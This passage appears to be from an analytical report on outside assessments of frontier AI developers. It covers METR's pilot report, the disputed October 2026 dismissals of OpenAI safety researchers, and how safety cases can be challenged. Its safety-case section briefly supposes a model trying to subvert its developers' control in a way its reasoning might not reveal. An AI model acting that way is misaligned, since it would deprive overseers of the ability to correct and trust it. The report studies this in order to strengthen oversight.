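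An agreement can give the company less control over publication. Companies in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve the report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements but said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Six weeks before OpenAI announced its assessors, it dismissed three members of its safety team. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, whose investigators had spent six days at OpenAI. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

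OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR.

Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that the IT department had not removed it when she asked. In a joint letter on October 8, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns to the press about how well OpenAI could monitor Astra.

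Balesni said he believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI answered the next day that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It said an internal investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed (BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026)).

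Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the investigation found. A company has to be able to dismiss people who misuse confidential information, including safety staff. But the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because those employees don't know exactly what the three did wrong.

The dismissals could have a large effect on what reviewers hear. If three employees know about a problem and each has a 40% chance of mentioning it to an assessor, the assessor hears about it 78% of the time. If the dismissals halve that chance for each employee, this falls to 49%. Nobody has measured whether this happened at OpenAI.

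The letter also expressed a fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside access. OpenAI instead signed a new agreement with METR, but Korbak thought the fear about restricted access had come true. He said OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back" the promise of "employee-like access".

Approving employees in advance might have one advantage, since those on the list know they are allowed to talk to Apollo. But Apollo has to inform OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. An employee with a complaint about a manager might not want the company to know about the conversation.

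### The argument over safety cases

The assessors need claims to check. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities can emerge unpredictably. By November, OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to use by its staff, and another before release.

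Similarly, Anthropic now recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument for safety, whereas its older policy relied on fixed levels of protection.

Apollo's assessment shows how someone can test such an argument by dividing it into claims:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' control.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not lead it to do so.
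- It has not attempted to do so during internal use.
- Its reasoning would reveal an attempt.

A reviewer can look for evidence against each claim separately, but the claims also depend on one another. If the fourth is false, a lack of known attempts is much weaker evidence for the third. In an informal discussion, a committee might miss this connection and count the two claims as independent reasons for confidence.

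Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, objects that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, when they should look for ways it could be unsafe. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The people preparing it had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and the work became a paperwork exercise.

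A company that has already used a model internally for months could make the same mistake. But this objection applies to a safety case that nobody challenges, and there are two ways to challenge one. A reviewer can require a list of the strongest counterarguments with a reply to each, and should write at least part of the list, because the original authors might include only objections they can answer. Alternatively, a second team can write a separate case that the system is dangerous. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases".

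In the simple sum, a second case could cancel the bias of the first. Suppose there are ten arguments for continuing and ten against, each with a weight of 1. The first team finds eight for and three against, so a committee that reads only its case gets a total of +5. A second team with the opposite bias finds three for and eight against. If the teams search independently, the probability that both miss any given argument is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Together they find an average of 8.6 arguments on each side, so the total averages zero even though both teams are biased.

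This works only if the second team has similar resources. If it only has time to find half as many arguments, the average total is +2.5, so half of the original tilt remains. In experiments, authentic dissenters prompted more ideas than devil's advocates did, so conviction may matter too. Outside assessors who really doubt a company's claims might therefore do better than employees assigned to attack them.

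### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Does it add novel arguments? | Do they arrive before the decision? | Can the company filter them? | Is its reply on record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of the pilot report | Yes, about the evidence and reasoning | No, they came months after release | Partly, through the evidence it shares | Partly, in an appendix |
| Reviews of the Opus 4.6 report | Yes, enough for a second version and review | No, the model was already in use | Partly, in the same way | Yes, in successive versions |
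| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Probably, but the main results are still to come | Possibly, for models still in training | Yes, through access and redactions | Refusals of access can be, but Transluce's terms promise no reply to findings |
| A safety case with no second reviewer | Few against continuing | Yes, if the company requires it first | Yes, because its own staff write it | Only if it has to answer counterarguments |

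The safety case is ready in time to affect the decision, but it comes from the side that wants to continue. Anthropic's outside reviews were more independent, but they came too late to affect the releases. A company could get an independent review in time by giving its draft case to an outside reviewer and withholding approval until the company has answered the review in writing. The pilot report took 67 days from the end of evidence collection to the final version, which would be a long delay for companies that release models every few months. Assessors already working inside the company could shorten that delay by checking claims during training.

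Transluce's published terms do not require a developer to wait for its findings before releasing a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that if assessors' findings have little influence on actual decisions, the assessments "may not amount to much".
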